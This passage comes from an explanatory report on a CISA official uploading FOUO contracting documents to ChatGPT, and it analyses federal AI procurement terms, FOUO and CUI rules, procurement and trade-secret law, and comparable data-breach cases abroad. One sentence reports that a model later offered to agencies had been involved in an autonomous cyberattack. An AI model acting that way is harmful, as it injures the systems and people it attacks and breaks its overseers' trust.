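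The deal did not automatically change anyone's account, so an official who logged in to a personal account on 7 August was still using it on consumer terms. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) told interested agencies to have their chief information officer, chief AI officer or another representative get in touch. OpenAI promised not to train on the prompts or replies of agencies that joined.

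If Gottumukkala stopped using ChatGPT in mid-July, as CISA says, the deal came too late to affect his uploads. Even in August, it would not have immediately made Enterprise suitable for FOUO files, because the service had no FedRAMP authorisation. FedRAMP reviews the security of cloud services at three main levels (Low, Moderate and High), based on how much harm a breach could do. On 18 August, FedRAMP (2025) put Enterprise first on its list of AI services for priority review, with authorisation at the Low level planned for early November.

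To get on that list, a company had to offer features such as central control of user accounts and guarantee that it would keep customers' data separate. Anything a model learned from an agency's data had to stay in that agency's environment unless the agency gave permission. These requirements address the fear that one customer's contract could turn up in another customer's chat, and consumer ChatGPT offered no such guarantee.

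### What has happened since

OpenAI took longer than planned to obtain the approval, but obtained a higher level. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Enterprise and the API had reached Moderate through FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that relies more on automated security evidence. FedRAMP's marketplace has an entry that appears to match, but it lists the service as certified at Moderate as of 9 January. The dates may differ because OpenAI first obtained a lower level in January and the entry now shows the newer one.

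The authorisation covers a separate edition of Enterprise, with extra restrictions and fewer features. Its web search, for example, uses pages that OpenAI has already copied and indexed instead of visiting live websites. An agency cannot convert an existing Enterprise workspace to this edition and has to set up a new one, although OpenAI can move users and their conversations across once. An agency that took the $1 offer in 2025 would therefore have had to move before it could rely on the new authorisation.

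Newer models have also reached government users. On 4 August 2026, Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through the FedRAMP-authorised version of Enterprise. One of the models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack a few weeks earlier. FedRAMP authorisation covers the security of the service that holds an agency's data, so it does not guarantee that a model will behave well when given the power to act.

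A 27-month agreement replaced the $1 deal on 1 October 2026, the day after it was due to expire. Agencies now pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and get half off their usage charges. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) extends the offer to state, local and tribal governments and says that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT.

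GSA's similar deals for Gemini and Claude were due to expire at the same time. GSA said in September that it was renewing agreements "where appropriate", but it is unclear whether it renewed those two.

### Federal rules on training with agency data

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo on buying AI, M-25-22, that told agencies to include contract terms barring companies from using nonpublic government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent, according to National Law Review. The restriction covers the model's output as well as the data an agency enters, according to an analysis on JD Supra. A model's summary of a confidential contract would therefore need the same protection as the contract.

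The OMB memo M-25-22 would not have protected the CISA files in an ordinary personal account. It covers AI "acquired by or on behalf of" agencies, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), and an official who signs up for a personal account is not buying AI for the government. If CISA arranged or paid for the account, the arrangement might have counted as a purchase, but the memo applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025.

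The memo also instructs agencies and does not itself bind the companies that sell to them. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* noted that the government would have to change its acquisition regulations to bind those companies. GSA began to fill this gap in 2026 with a standard contract clause on government data in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

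The June draft of GSA's AI contract clause banned training on government data, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. It probably kept the ban, because Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes many changes from the draft but doesn't mention the ban being dropped.

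Companies that host or maintain the system for the contractor can access government data only as needed for the contract. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that result from the government's use of the AI and reveal how the government works. A log of questions about CISA's suppliers could fall into this category even if it contained no contract text.

Where GSA's AI contract clause applies, it overrides a company's terms of service and any agreement a user accepts by clicking a button, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This is the most important provision for a comparison with consumer ChatGPT. A contractor must also report a material violation to the government within 72 hours.

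| | An agency buying AI under GSA's clause | An individual opening a personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the terms | A contracting officer acting for the government | The account holder |
| Whose terms prevail in a conflict | The government's | OpenAI's |
| Training on the data | Banned in the June 2026 draft, and probably still banned | Allowed unless the user opts out |
| Who can expect to hear of a material violation | The contracting officer, within 72 hours | The clause gives the agency no right to be told |

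GSA says its latest agreement with OpenAI includes its AI terms and conditions. Agencies with older contracts may not have the new clause, since contracting officers can decide whether to add it.

Even now, neither the memo nor the clause would apply to an official who pasted a contract into a personal account. M-25-22 also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally while doing the work, according to ETO AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*. GSA's clause generally does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally. A supplier with a copy of the same contract could therefore put it into a chatbot without breaking either rule, although other confidentiality terms might forbid it.

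### What these versions do not fix

With a business or government version, an outside company may still hold the files. OpenAI owns and runs the FedRAMP edition of Enterprise, so an uploaded contract sits on a system the agency does not operate. The agency gets better terms and more control, but a break-in at OpenAI could still expose the agency's conversations. ChatGPT Gov shifts some of the agency's dependence from OpenAI to Microsoft. Zero data retention leaves the least data behind, but the customer has to trust the provider to follow the agreement.

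Agencies also have to match the authorisation level to the material. Federal rules generally require at least Moderate protection for CUI, so the Low authorisation planned for November 2025 would not have been enough for CUI contracts. A Moderate authorisation does not cover classified information, nor does it permit employees to upload all unclassified material. OpenAI describes the authorisation as subject to each agency's policies and decisions.

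An agency can also approve a chatbot but forbid its use with some unclassified documents. DHS, for example, excluded CUI with special designations from DHSChat. If one of Gottumukkala's contracts had carried such a designation as well as the FOUO marking, DHS's rules would have barred it from DHSChat too.

Keeping a document inside the department also does not ensure that only the right employees see it. DHSChat users can share a workspace with up to ten colleagues. If an employee evaluating bids uploaded them and shared the workspace with someone outside the evaluation team, that person might see a company's confidential prices even if the text never left federal networks.

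The risk could grow if departments connect chatbots to their internal files. When DHSChat launched, Boyce hoped to add a "secure internal knowledge hub" where employees could ask about policies and other internal information. Before answering, such a system would have to check which documents each employee was allowed to read. Otherwise an employee without access to a restricted contract could learn its contents by asking an ordinary question, even if the model had never been trained on it.

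## Why unclassified contracting documents may not be disclosed

Officials must keep some unclassified documents private. Classification protects national security secrets, while a contract file may hold a company's confidential prices or details of an agency's network. DHS used the FOUO marking for some of this information. Laws on bids, trade secrets and public records also apply to a file's contents, whatever its marking. DHS has not said what kind of contracting documents Gottumukkala uploaded, so it is unclear which of those laws covered them.

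### What FOUO covers

The Department of Homeland Security's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004) defines FOUO as sensitive unclassified information that could harm someone's privacy or welfare, a federal programme or other work of national importance if disclosed without permission. DHS issued this directive, its first on FOUO, in May 2004 and replaced it in January 2005 with Management Directive 11042.1, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Homeland Security Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*. The 2005 directive kept the definition.

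The 2004 directive lists eleven types of FOUO information, and a contract could fit several of them. Its prices might qualify as information that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) may exempt from release, or as "information that could be sold for profit". A contract for software or network services might also list the applications DHS runs and their versions, and describe how its systems connect. The department treated all of these details as FOUO, so the CISA files could have been marked because of them rather than because of prices.

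The 2005 directive allows "any DHS employee, detailee, or contractor" to mark information of the listed types "For Official Use Only", as quoted in CoSSaR's *Information Security Guide* (2015), written for a University of Washington research centre that worked with DHS. Supervisors and managers can also mark other information that originates under their authority.

Before sharing an FOUO document, the person holding it must decide that the recipient needs it to carry out or assist an authorised government function. DHS calls this a "need-to-know". The recipient does not need a security clearance.

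The rules for sending FOUO material are fairly relaxed. Under the 2004 directive, employees could send it by first-class mail or ordinary fax. They were supposed to encrypt emails or use a secure system, but could use regular email if that was impractical. Any computer system that stored FOUO material needed formal security approval, and employees could not put the material on a public website or send it to a personal email account. DHS kept both bans after the 2005 revision.

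Neither directive was written with chatbots in mind. The closest rule is probably the ban on personal email, because uploading a file to a personal ChatGPT account also leaves a copy with a private company, in an account the employee controls. Whether giving a file to OpenAI counts as disclosing it is a separate question.

DHS at first required employees to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering FOUO information, and began asking congressional aides to sign one too. It dropped the requirement in January 2005, according to OMB Watch's *DHS Cancels Nondisclosure Agreements for Unclassified Information*.

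### How CUI changes the rules

President Obama created the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) system in November 2010, through Executive Order 13556, to replace the markings that agencies had invented for themselves, which numbered more than 100 by 2008. The detailed rules are in Title 32, Part 2002 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016).

The criteria for CUI are stricter than those for FOUO. Information qualifies only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or specifically permits agencies to control it. An agency's general power to manage its own affairs is not enough, so a supervisor cannot make a document CUI just by deciding it is sensitive. The National Archives, which runs the programme, publishes a registry of the approved categories. They include source selection information, which agencies use to choose between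 bidders, and companies' proprietary information.

Agencies may share CUI if doing so serves a lawful government purpose and no specific restriction forbids it. Before sending it outside the executive branch, an employee must reasonably expect the recipients to be authorised to receive it and to know the basics of handling it. Whenever feasible, the agency should also have a written agreement requiring the recipient to follow the CUI rules. OpenAI did not promise to follow those rules in its consumer terms.

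The rules also require an employee who prints, scans or photocopies CUI to ensure that the equipment does not retain the data. Otherwise, the agency must wipe the equipment. A paraphrase counts as reuse of the original information, so a chatbot's summary of a contract containing CUI would normally need protection too.

Under the 2016 rules, old markings such as FOUO are void and no longer indicate that a document needs protection. But information that meets the CUI test needs protection even without a CUI marking. An investigator would therefore have to read the CISA files to find out whether they contained CUI.

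DHS was still moving from the old labels to CUI when the uploads took place. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, reported in its *Annual Report to the President of the United States* that DHS was among the roughly half of federal agencies that had finished their CUI policies by the end of September 2024. Many agencies had slowed their work on these policies after June 2022, when the National Security Council began considering whether to revise or replace the executive order. The agencies reported their own progress, and a completed policy does not mean that employees have stopped using the old labels.

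Some DHS employees evidently had not switched from FOUO to Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) markings, given the FOUO marking on the CISA files. The Coast Guard later told its members to start marking new documents as CUI "effective immediately", according to HSToday's *Coast Guard Adopts Controlled Unclassified Information Framework to Better Protect Sensitive Information*. Members had to type the marking by hand because the Coast Guard was still developing software to add it automatically. A permanent policy was to follow.

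In *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026), dated 2 September, the Information Security Oversight Office rescinded the implementation deadlines it had set in 2020. It told agencies that they must all still have a working CUI programme and restated what each programme must contain. On 30 March, about two months after Politico's story, it had issued separate guidance on using CUI with AI, according to its *ISOO Notices*.

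### The unfinished rule for contractors

The CUI regulations bind federal agencies directly but reach companies only through contracts and other agreements. In July 2023, DHS added its own contract clauses on handling CUI and reporting incidents (Crowell & Moring, *Homeland Cybersecurity*, 2023). A DHS supplier could therefore have been contractually required to protect the same kind of information that Gottumukkala uploaded.

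The government still has no uniform contract clause for controlled unclassified information (CUI). The council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, proposed one on 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). That version would have required agencies to list the CUI in each contract on a standard form and contractors to report suspected incidents within eight hours.

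The council published a revised proposal on 23 June 2026 as part of a wider rewrite of the acquisition rules. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), it would subject civilian agencies' contractors to the kind of obligations traditionally applied to defence contractors. Comments closed on 23 July. In *Last Call* (2026), Crowell & Moring called the proposal "a significant compliance commitment" for companies, but expected it to make the rules clearer and more uniform. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final version.

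The rule, if finished, would govern how contractors handle CUI. Gottumukkala was a federal official already subject to the CUI regulations and DHS policy, so the rule would not have determined whether he could upload the files.

### The Procurement Integrity Act

The Procurement Integrity Act protects information about a competition for a federal contract until the agency picks a winner, however the document is marked. It covers information companies submit with their bids, such as costs, prices and labour rates, and information the agency prepares to evaluate those bids. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Obtaining and Disclosing Certain Information* lists price evaluations, rankings of competitors and evaluation panels' reports among the protected agency material. The Act does not cover information that is already public.

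Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on disclosing and obtaining procurement information*, it is illegal to "knowingly disclose" this material before the contract is awarded. The ban applies to current and former federal officials and to people who act for the government or advise it on a purchase, if their position gave them access, as the Department of Justice's *Procurement Integrity* also explains. It would cover an acting agency director. A separate provision makes it illegal for anyone, including a rival bidder, to knowingly obtain the information before the award.

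The criminal penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine or both applies only if prosecutors prove that the person exchanged the information for something of value, or acted to gain a competitive advantage or give one to somebody else. Nobody has accused Gottumukkala of either.

A civil case does not require such a motive. The Attorney General can seek up to $50,000 per violation from an individual, plus twice any payment the person received or offered, and up to $500,000 per violation from an organisation. The government would still have to show that the disclosure was knowing and that the Act covered the information. An agency can also cancel the competition or discipline the employee.

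A marking can matter only when a document is not one of the listed types. The agency head, a designated official or the contracting officer can still protect such a document by deciding that disclosing it would jeopardise the purchase and having it marked "source selection information". An FOUO marking is not a substitute, because any employee can apply it without making that decision.

### The Trade Secrets Act

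The Trade Secrets Act can protect a company's information long after a contract is awarded. It makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information they learn through their work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. Besides secret formulas and designs, the Act covers a company's operations and confidential figures on its income, profits, losses and spending. A bidder's cost breakdown would be a typical example.

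An offender can receive a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must lose their government job. The statute does not specify what the employee must know. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the employee must at least know that the law, a regulation or official agency policy forbids the disclosure. A "For Official Use Only" marking on every page could therefore be evidence that an official knew this, though the marking does not turn ordinary information into a trade secret.

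The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a supplier cannot sue an official or agency under the Act itself. The supplier can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully, but this helps little once the information is out.

### What the Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold

FOIA requires agencies to release records that people request, unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions mostly allow an agency to withhold information without requiring it to. FOIA binds agencies rather than individual employees, and it has no penalty for leaking an exempt record. An official who leaked one would not violate FOIA's exemptions, but might break another law or a department policy.

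Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from a person or company. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

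The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Three of them would have kept a requirement to show genuine harm.

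This ruling makes it easier to withhold a bidder's prices, because most companies keep them private and agencies usually promise to protect bids. The Trade Secrets Act generally also covers information that qualifies for Exemption 4, so an agency often cannot legally release it.

Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency would not normally have to hand over to an opponent in a lawsuit. Agencies often use it to withhold records of their deliberations, and must then show that a document came before a decision and formed part of the discussion leading to it. An evaluator's opinion of a bid would usually pass this test. The agency may still have to release purely factual passages if it can separate them from the opinions.

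The exemption also protects some of the government's own commercial information. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court recognised a limited privilege for confidential information that an agency generates while preparing to award a contract. The privilege exists because early release could put the government at a disadvantage in the negotiations, so it expires once the agency awards the contract or withdraws the offer.

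Since 2016, an agency relying on an exemption has also had to reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids the release.

### One contract file, four kinds of information

Suppose CISA wants to hire a company to monitor its networks for a year and receives bids from two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Its file contains Alder's prices, CISA's estimate that the work should cost $10 million, the evaluators' notes on both bids and, eventually, an $8.5 million contract with Alder. The table shows which laws would normally cover each part.

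| Part of the file | Before the award | After the award |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's prices | The Procurement Integrity Act and Trade Secrets Act forbid disclosure. Exemption 4 lets CISA refuse a FOIA request. | The total becomes public. The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 may still protect the detailed prices. |
| CISA's $10 million estimate | The Procurement Integrity Act applies if the estimate is part of the price evaluation or an official has had it marked as source selection information. Exemption 5 should apply. | The Procurement Integrity Act no longer applies. Exemption 5 gives weaker protection. |
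| The evaluators' notes | The Procurement Integrity Act forbids disclosure, and Exemption 5 covers the opinions. The Trade Secrets Act covers any confidential business information in the notes. | Exemption 5 may still cover the opinions, and the Trade Secrets Act the companies' information. |
| The contract's total value, $8.5 million | Until the award, this is only Alder's proposed price and has the same protection. | Normally none, because the government publishes it. |

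CISA's estimate is the hardest part to match to a law against disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act normally would not apply, because CISA produced the estimate itself, and the Procurement Integrity Act does not list government estimates by name. An agency that wants to be sure the Procurement Integrity Act protects its estimate should have it marked as source selection information.

Birch's prices would be protected longer than Alder's. Birch lost, so its price never becomes a government contract price, and another statute generally prevents agencies from releasing a losing company's competitive proposal under FOIA.

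The same page can contain both public and protected figures. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency within DHS, released an order under a Northrop Grumman contract for a system to track detainees and manage bed space and transport. The agency left dollar totals of $14,501,669 and $12,209,426 visible but blacked out many other entries under Exemption 4, marking them "b4". Uploading the unredacted version to ChatGPT would have given OpenAI the hidden entries too.

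### What a rival could do with the file

A leaked estimate can raise the price the government pays. Suppose the work would cost Alder $8 million, and it plans to bid $8.5 million for a profit of $500,000. It then learns that CISA expects to pay $10 million. Alder could bid $9.5 million and still be below the agency's estimate. If it won, its profit would triple to $1.5 million, and taxpayers would pay $1 million more for the same work.

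The higher bid is risky because Birch might undercut it. If Alder thought it had an 80% chance of winning at $8.5 million, its expected profit would be:

0.8 × $500,000 = $400,000

If it bid $9.5 million, it would need only a 27% chance of winning to do as well, since 0.27 × $1.5 million is about $400,000. The estimate is therefore most valuable to a company that expects little competition.

Learning Birch's price would remove much of the guesswork. The next table assumes that CISA will choose the cheapest acceptable bid and that Birch has offered $9.2 million.

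| What Alder has learned | Alder's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing confidential | $8.5 million | Alder wins and makes $500,000 |
| CISA's $10 million estimate | $9.5 million | Alder loses to Birch, and CISA pays $700,000 more than it would have |
| Birch's $9.2 million bid | $9.1 million | Alder wins and makes $1.1 million, and CISA pays $600,000 more |

In this example, Alder overreaches because of the estimate, but the government still pays more. A leak can sometimes lower the price. If Birch had offered $8.3 million, Alder could have cut its bid to $8.2 million and saved CISA $100,000. But Birch would have lost a contract it should have won, and companies that expect their prices to leak may stop bidding or hold back their best offers.

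If CISA were also judging quality, Alder could use the evaluators' notes to improve its proposal. If the evaluators thought Alder had too few analysts on night shifts, it could add some before submitting its final offer. It might also copy a method the evaluators had praised in Birch's proposal.

Much of this information loses value quickly. Once CISA signs the contract, Alder can no longer use the estimate or Birch's price to win that competition, although both might help it prepare for the next one. A person who opened the stored file in August 2025 could have used it in a competition that was still under way. A model released a year later would probably have come too late for that competition, even if it had memorized the price exactly.

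Technical details can stay useful for longer. An attacker would care little about what CISA paid for its monitoring software but might want to know which product it bought, where it was installed and what the software didn't monitor. The procurement laws offer limited protection for an agency's own network details after the award, so FOUO and CUI rules may matter more for those details.

### The complaint that agencies mark too much

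The FOUO marking is weak evidence that a document is dangerous. In its 2004 directive, DHS acknowledged that the marking does not automatically exempt a document from FOIA, and it required staff to review each request case by case. The CUI rules also require agencies to base FOIA decisions on a document's contents and the law, regardless of any marking.

Much contract information is already public. Agencies advertise most large purchases online, often with a full description of the work, and USAspending.gov lists the supplier, purpose and value of most federal contracts. In 2025 a losing bidder in a negotiated competition could also ask the agency for the winner's overall price and technical rating. If the main terms of the CISA contracts were already online, uploading the files may have done almost no harm.

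People have complained about excessive marking since DHS began using FOUO. In 2005, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the department that its revised directive "essentially places a cloak of secrecy over the entire agency" (*DHS Closes Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information*). The Congressional Research Service (2006) found that agencies had no uniform definition of sensitive unclassified information and no consistent policies for protecting or releasing it.

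The National Security Archive (2006), a private research group, examined the policies of 37 major agencies and their divisions. Only eight had policies authorised by a statute or regulation, while 24 followed rules they had written themselves. In 2014, staff of the House oversight committee criticised the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, for "pseudo-classification" using a different marking for sensitive information.

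CUI has not ended the confusion. In February 2026, the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) described 40 types of unclassified document that one office had produced for the same operation. Of these, 28 either lacked the required box identifying who controlled the information or still used the old FOUO marking. This suggests that markings are often a poor guide to what the law requires, although the report covered the Pentagon rather than DHS, and a missing box does not show that a document was harmless.

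These complaints are a good reason not to treat the marking as proof of harm, but they do not show that an employee can ignore it. Under the CUI rules, someone who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it, even anonymously, but should keep protecting the document until the agency decides. Marking information as CUI when it does not qualify may also be a misuse of the system under those rules, so excessive marking should be corrected.

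A marking is often the only practical guide for someone about to upload a file. Under the Interior Department's 2026 policy, McMaster made employees responsible for judging whether data is sensitive, from its markings or by asking for guidance. An official who does not know whether a contract's prices are public can still see the marking and ask the contracting officer.

The CUI rules also forbid agencies to remove a document's protection to conceal an unauthorised disclosure or avoid accountability for it. If DHS concluded that the CISA files had never needed to be marked for protection, it would have to base that conclusion on their contents at the time.

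### Which laws covered the CISA files

"Contracting documents" could describe any part of the hypothetical file, or something outside it, such as a draft description of the work. Without seeing the files, nobody outside the government can tell whether the uploads included information protected by the Procurement Integrity Act or Trade Secrets Act, information protected only by DHS policy, or nothing that still needed protection.

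The Procurement Integrity Act's ban on disclosing information before an award would not have applied to any contracts CISA had signed before Gottumukkala uploaded them. The Trade Secrets Act might still have applied if the files included a supplier's confidential costs. It would probably have had little relevance if CISA staff had written everything in the files, but the documents could still have revealed the agency's plans.

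A FOIA release could help show what the files contained even if DHS blacked out most of the text, because agencies normally have to show which exemption they used for each deletion. Many deletions under "(b)(4)" would suggest that the files contained companies' commercial information, while many under "(b)(5)" would suggest internal deliberation or the government's own estimates. If DHS released the documents in full, it would be hard to argue that they were still sensitive, though a price that was harmless by then might have been valuable to a bidder in summer 2025.

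## Whether the upload was itself a disclosure, and how similar cases were judged

Regulators and agencies abroad have treated similar uploads to ChatGPT as data breaches, even without finding that anyone outside OpenAI saw the data. Their reasoning supports the view that Gottumukkala disclosed the contract files just by uploading them. But his case differs from the most similar ones because he had permission to use ChatGPT.

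### Whether giving a file to OpenAI is a disclosure

The argument that the upload was a disclosure is that CISA lost control of the files. Before the upload, CISA could decide who read them and when to destroy them. Afterwards, OpenAI also had copies, and there is no public sign that CISA had an agreement limiting what the company could do with them.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2004 FOUO directive supports this argument. It forbids staff to pass FOUO information "in any manner" to unauthorised people, and defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of information". By that definition, an OpenAI employee who could open the chat had access to the contract, whether or not they looked. The 2005 version may word these points differently.

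The counterargument is that giving a company a file to store does not release it to the public. Agencies routinely share documents with contractors and cloud companies, and this isn't treated as a leak. The 2004 directive let employees send FOUO papers by commercial courier, so DHS accepted that private companies would sometimes carry its sensitive documents. On this view, the upload would count as a disclosure only if someone at OpenAI or elsewhere had read the file.

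How well the courier comparison works depends on the account's settings. A courier may not open the envelope and use the contents to improve its business. OpenAI's consumer terms allowed it to do roughly that, and did not require it to keep the contents confidential. If Gottumukkala used a Temporary Chat, OpenAI was more like an email company holding a copy for a month, although it still had not agreed to follow DHS's rules. If he used the default settings, it is fair to say he disclosed the files to OpenAI, but not that he made them public.

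### What the permission covered

DHS's older rules distinguish access to a system from permission to put a document on it. Under the 2004 directive, officials could post FOUO information on the department's intranet, but first had to determine that everyone with access needed to know it and that the benefits outweighed the risk. If officials had to make that judgment for DHS's own intranet, an exception to use ChatGPT is very unlikely to have removed the need for it on an outside company's servers.

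DHS blocked ChatGPT over concern that sensitive information could be "retained or reused outside federal systems", according to TechRepublic. Unblocking the tool for one official did not address that concern unless the exception also limited what he could upload or what OpenAI could do with the material.

Gottumukkala's rank may give him a better defence than the exception does, though CISA did not raise this defence in the statements reporters quoted. Under the 2004 directive, the person holding an FOUO document decides who needs to know its contents. A manager responsible for the document, or for the person who wrote it, can also remove the marking. As acting director, Gottumukkala was probably such a manager for many CISA documents, so he might have been entitled to approve the sharing.

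That defence has several weaknesses. Training a commercial model is not a government function that would justify sharing the files, and there is no sign that DHS had approved consumer ChatGPT to store FOUO material. If a file contained another agency's information, Gottumukkala had to follow that agency's rules. He also could not waive a supplier's legal protection for its prices.

There is also no sign that he made such a decision. He met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel in August about handling FOUO material, which suggests that they saw the upload as a mistake rather than an authorised release.

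### The child protection case in Victoria

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. A department lawyer noticed unusual language in the report. One passage presented evidence of danger to the child as a sign of good parenting. The department withdrew the report and told the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC).

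OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) contained the first findings by an Australian privacy commissioner on an employee's use of generative AI at work, according to *GenAI in the workplace* by the law firm Corrs. OVIC found that entering the family's details into ChatGPT was an "unauthorised disclosure" to OpenAI. It reasoned that the department had lost control of the information, and that OpenAI could decide how to use it and whether to share it. OVIC cited no evidence that anyone else had seen the details and did not treat such evidence as necessary.

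OVIC overstated OpenAI's rights when it wrote that the company gains "ownership" of what people enter. Users kept ownership under the terms that covered personal accounts in 2025. But a company can control a copy of a document without owning the information in it, so OVIC's main argument still holds.

The investigators had trouble proving what the worker entered. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and the department's logs showed only who had visited the website. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names. Names appeared throughout the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and a worker trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and put them back. Interviews with colleagues also indicated that the worker had typed clients' names while demonstrating the tool. DHS probably has better evidence,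 because CISA's sensors reportedly flagged the uploads themselves.

OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the information and keep it accurate. The department had general policies on technology and privacy, but had not blocked ChatGPT or given ordinary staff any rules or training on it. OVIC ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff by 5 November 2024 and keep them blocked for two years.

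The department accepted that it had breached both duties. But it maintained that nobody could definitively confirm the worker had entered personal information, and it called the case an isolated incident. Its review of 796 cases handled by the worker's unit had found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use.

DHS would do better on OVIC's test of reasonable steps, because it had written rules, a default block and its own chatbot. But an investigator applying it would probably focus on the exception that lifted the block for the person who then uploaded the files.

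OVIC has since described the general rule more cautiously. Its *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) advises that entering personal information into a public tool "may contravene" the state's rules on disclosure and security. Storing the information outside Victoria may also break a separate rule on sending data across borders.

### The spreadsheet in New South Wales

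Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without authorisation. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows of information about people in a housing programme. The authority announced the breach in early October, almost seven months later, as GovTechReview's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) reported.

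In its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected. It reported no evidence that the information had become public, but added that "this cannot be ruled out". In *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, published after a forensic analysis, the authority put the number at 2,031 and judged the risk of misuse to be low. The information included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health details.

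The authority consistently said that the breach occurred when the worker uploaded the data. It described ChatGPT as a third-party platform but also reported no evidence that "a third party" had accessed the spreadsheet, evidently meaning that it had found no evidence that anyone other than OpenAI had the data. Investigators were monitoring the internet and the dark web. This monitoring could reveal a published or stolen copy, but not whether OpenAI had trained on the file.

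The authority contacted the people affected, notified the state's privacy commissioner and added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. It also commissioned an independent review, which found weaknesses in governance, training and data security.

The authority published the file's size, its upload dates and the kinds of information it contained without releasing the spreadsheet itself. DHS could describe the CISA files in similar detail without disclosing a supplier's prices.

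### Other uploads and the limits of the comparison

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took a similar view after receiving several reports of employees entering patients' or customers' details into chatbots. It warned in *Caution* (2024) that the company offering the chatbot could gain unauthorised access to this data. One report concerned a family doctor's assistant who entered patient information into a program based on ChatGPT, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024). The city of Eindhoven later reported its employees' uploads to public AI tools as a data leak even though their scope and impact were unclear, according to *AI in the Workplace* by the lawyer Westhoeve (2026).

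Samsung is the best-known corporate example. Its engineers uploaded confidential documents and source code to ChatGPT in 2023, according to the OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026). The entry calls this a leak and stresses that the data went to servers beyond Samsung's control. It is an AI-generated summary that the OECD does not present as its official view, so it carries much less weight than the Australian investigations.

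| Case | Evidence that anyone beyond the chatbot company saw the data | What counted as the breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2023 | None cited | Disclosure to OpenAI and loss of control | A finding against the department and an order to block chatbots for child protection staff |
| New South Wales, 2025 | None found | The unauthorised upload | Notices to 2,031 people, an independent review and new controls |
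| Dutch doctor's assistant | None mentioned in the news report | Sharing patient data with the chatbot company | A public warning from the regulator |
| Samsung, 2023 | None mentioned in the OECD summary | Loss of control over confidential material | The OECD's monitor recorded it as a leak |

These cases are good evidence that organisations often treat the upload as the breach, but weaker evidence of how a US court or agency would classify the CISA files. The three public cases concerned personal data, and privacy laws often impose duties on whoever holds such data, even if nobody misuses it. Contracting documents mostly fall under different laws. In addition, the workers in Victoria and New South Wales had no special permission to use ChatGPT, so neither investigation had to decide how far such permission extends.

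### What DHS had to do after the alerts

DHS's 2004 directive requires employees to report even a "suspected compromise" of FOUO information to the local security official and the document's originator by the next working day, so DHS could act without proof that a stranger had read the files. Incidents involving DHS computer systems must also be reported to the relevant computer security response centre. If the compromise could physically endanger someone or expose a planned operation, senior managers must be told without delay.

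The next step is an inquiry into the incident's cause and effect and possible discipline, but the 2004 directive requires an inquiry only when the originator requests one. The policy Politico described has no such condition, so DHS may have since removed it.

The condition would have been awkward at CISA, since the originator could have been an employee several levels below the acting director and would have had to request an inquiry into him. Senior DHS officials took charge of the review instead, so at least the people in charge did not work for Gottumukkala.

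To find the cause, the reviewers would need to know why CISA granted the exception, what Gottumukkala thought it allowed and why the sensors did not stop the files. To find the effect, they would need the files, the account's settings and any records of who had opened the chats. Even a clear breach of the rules might justify retraining rather than a harsher penalty if its effect was small.

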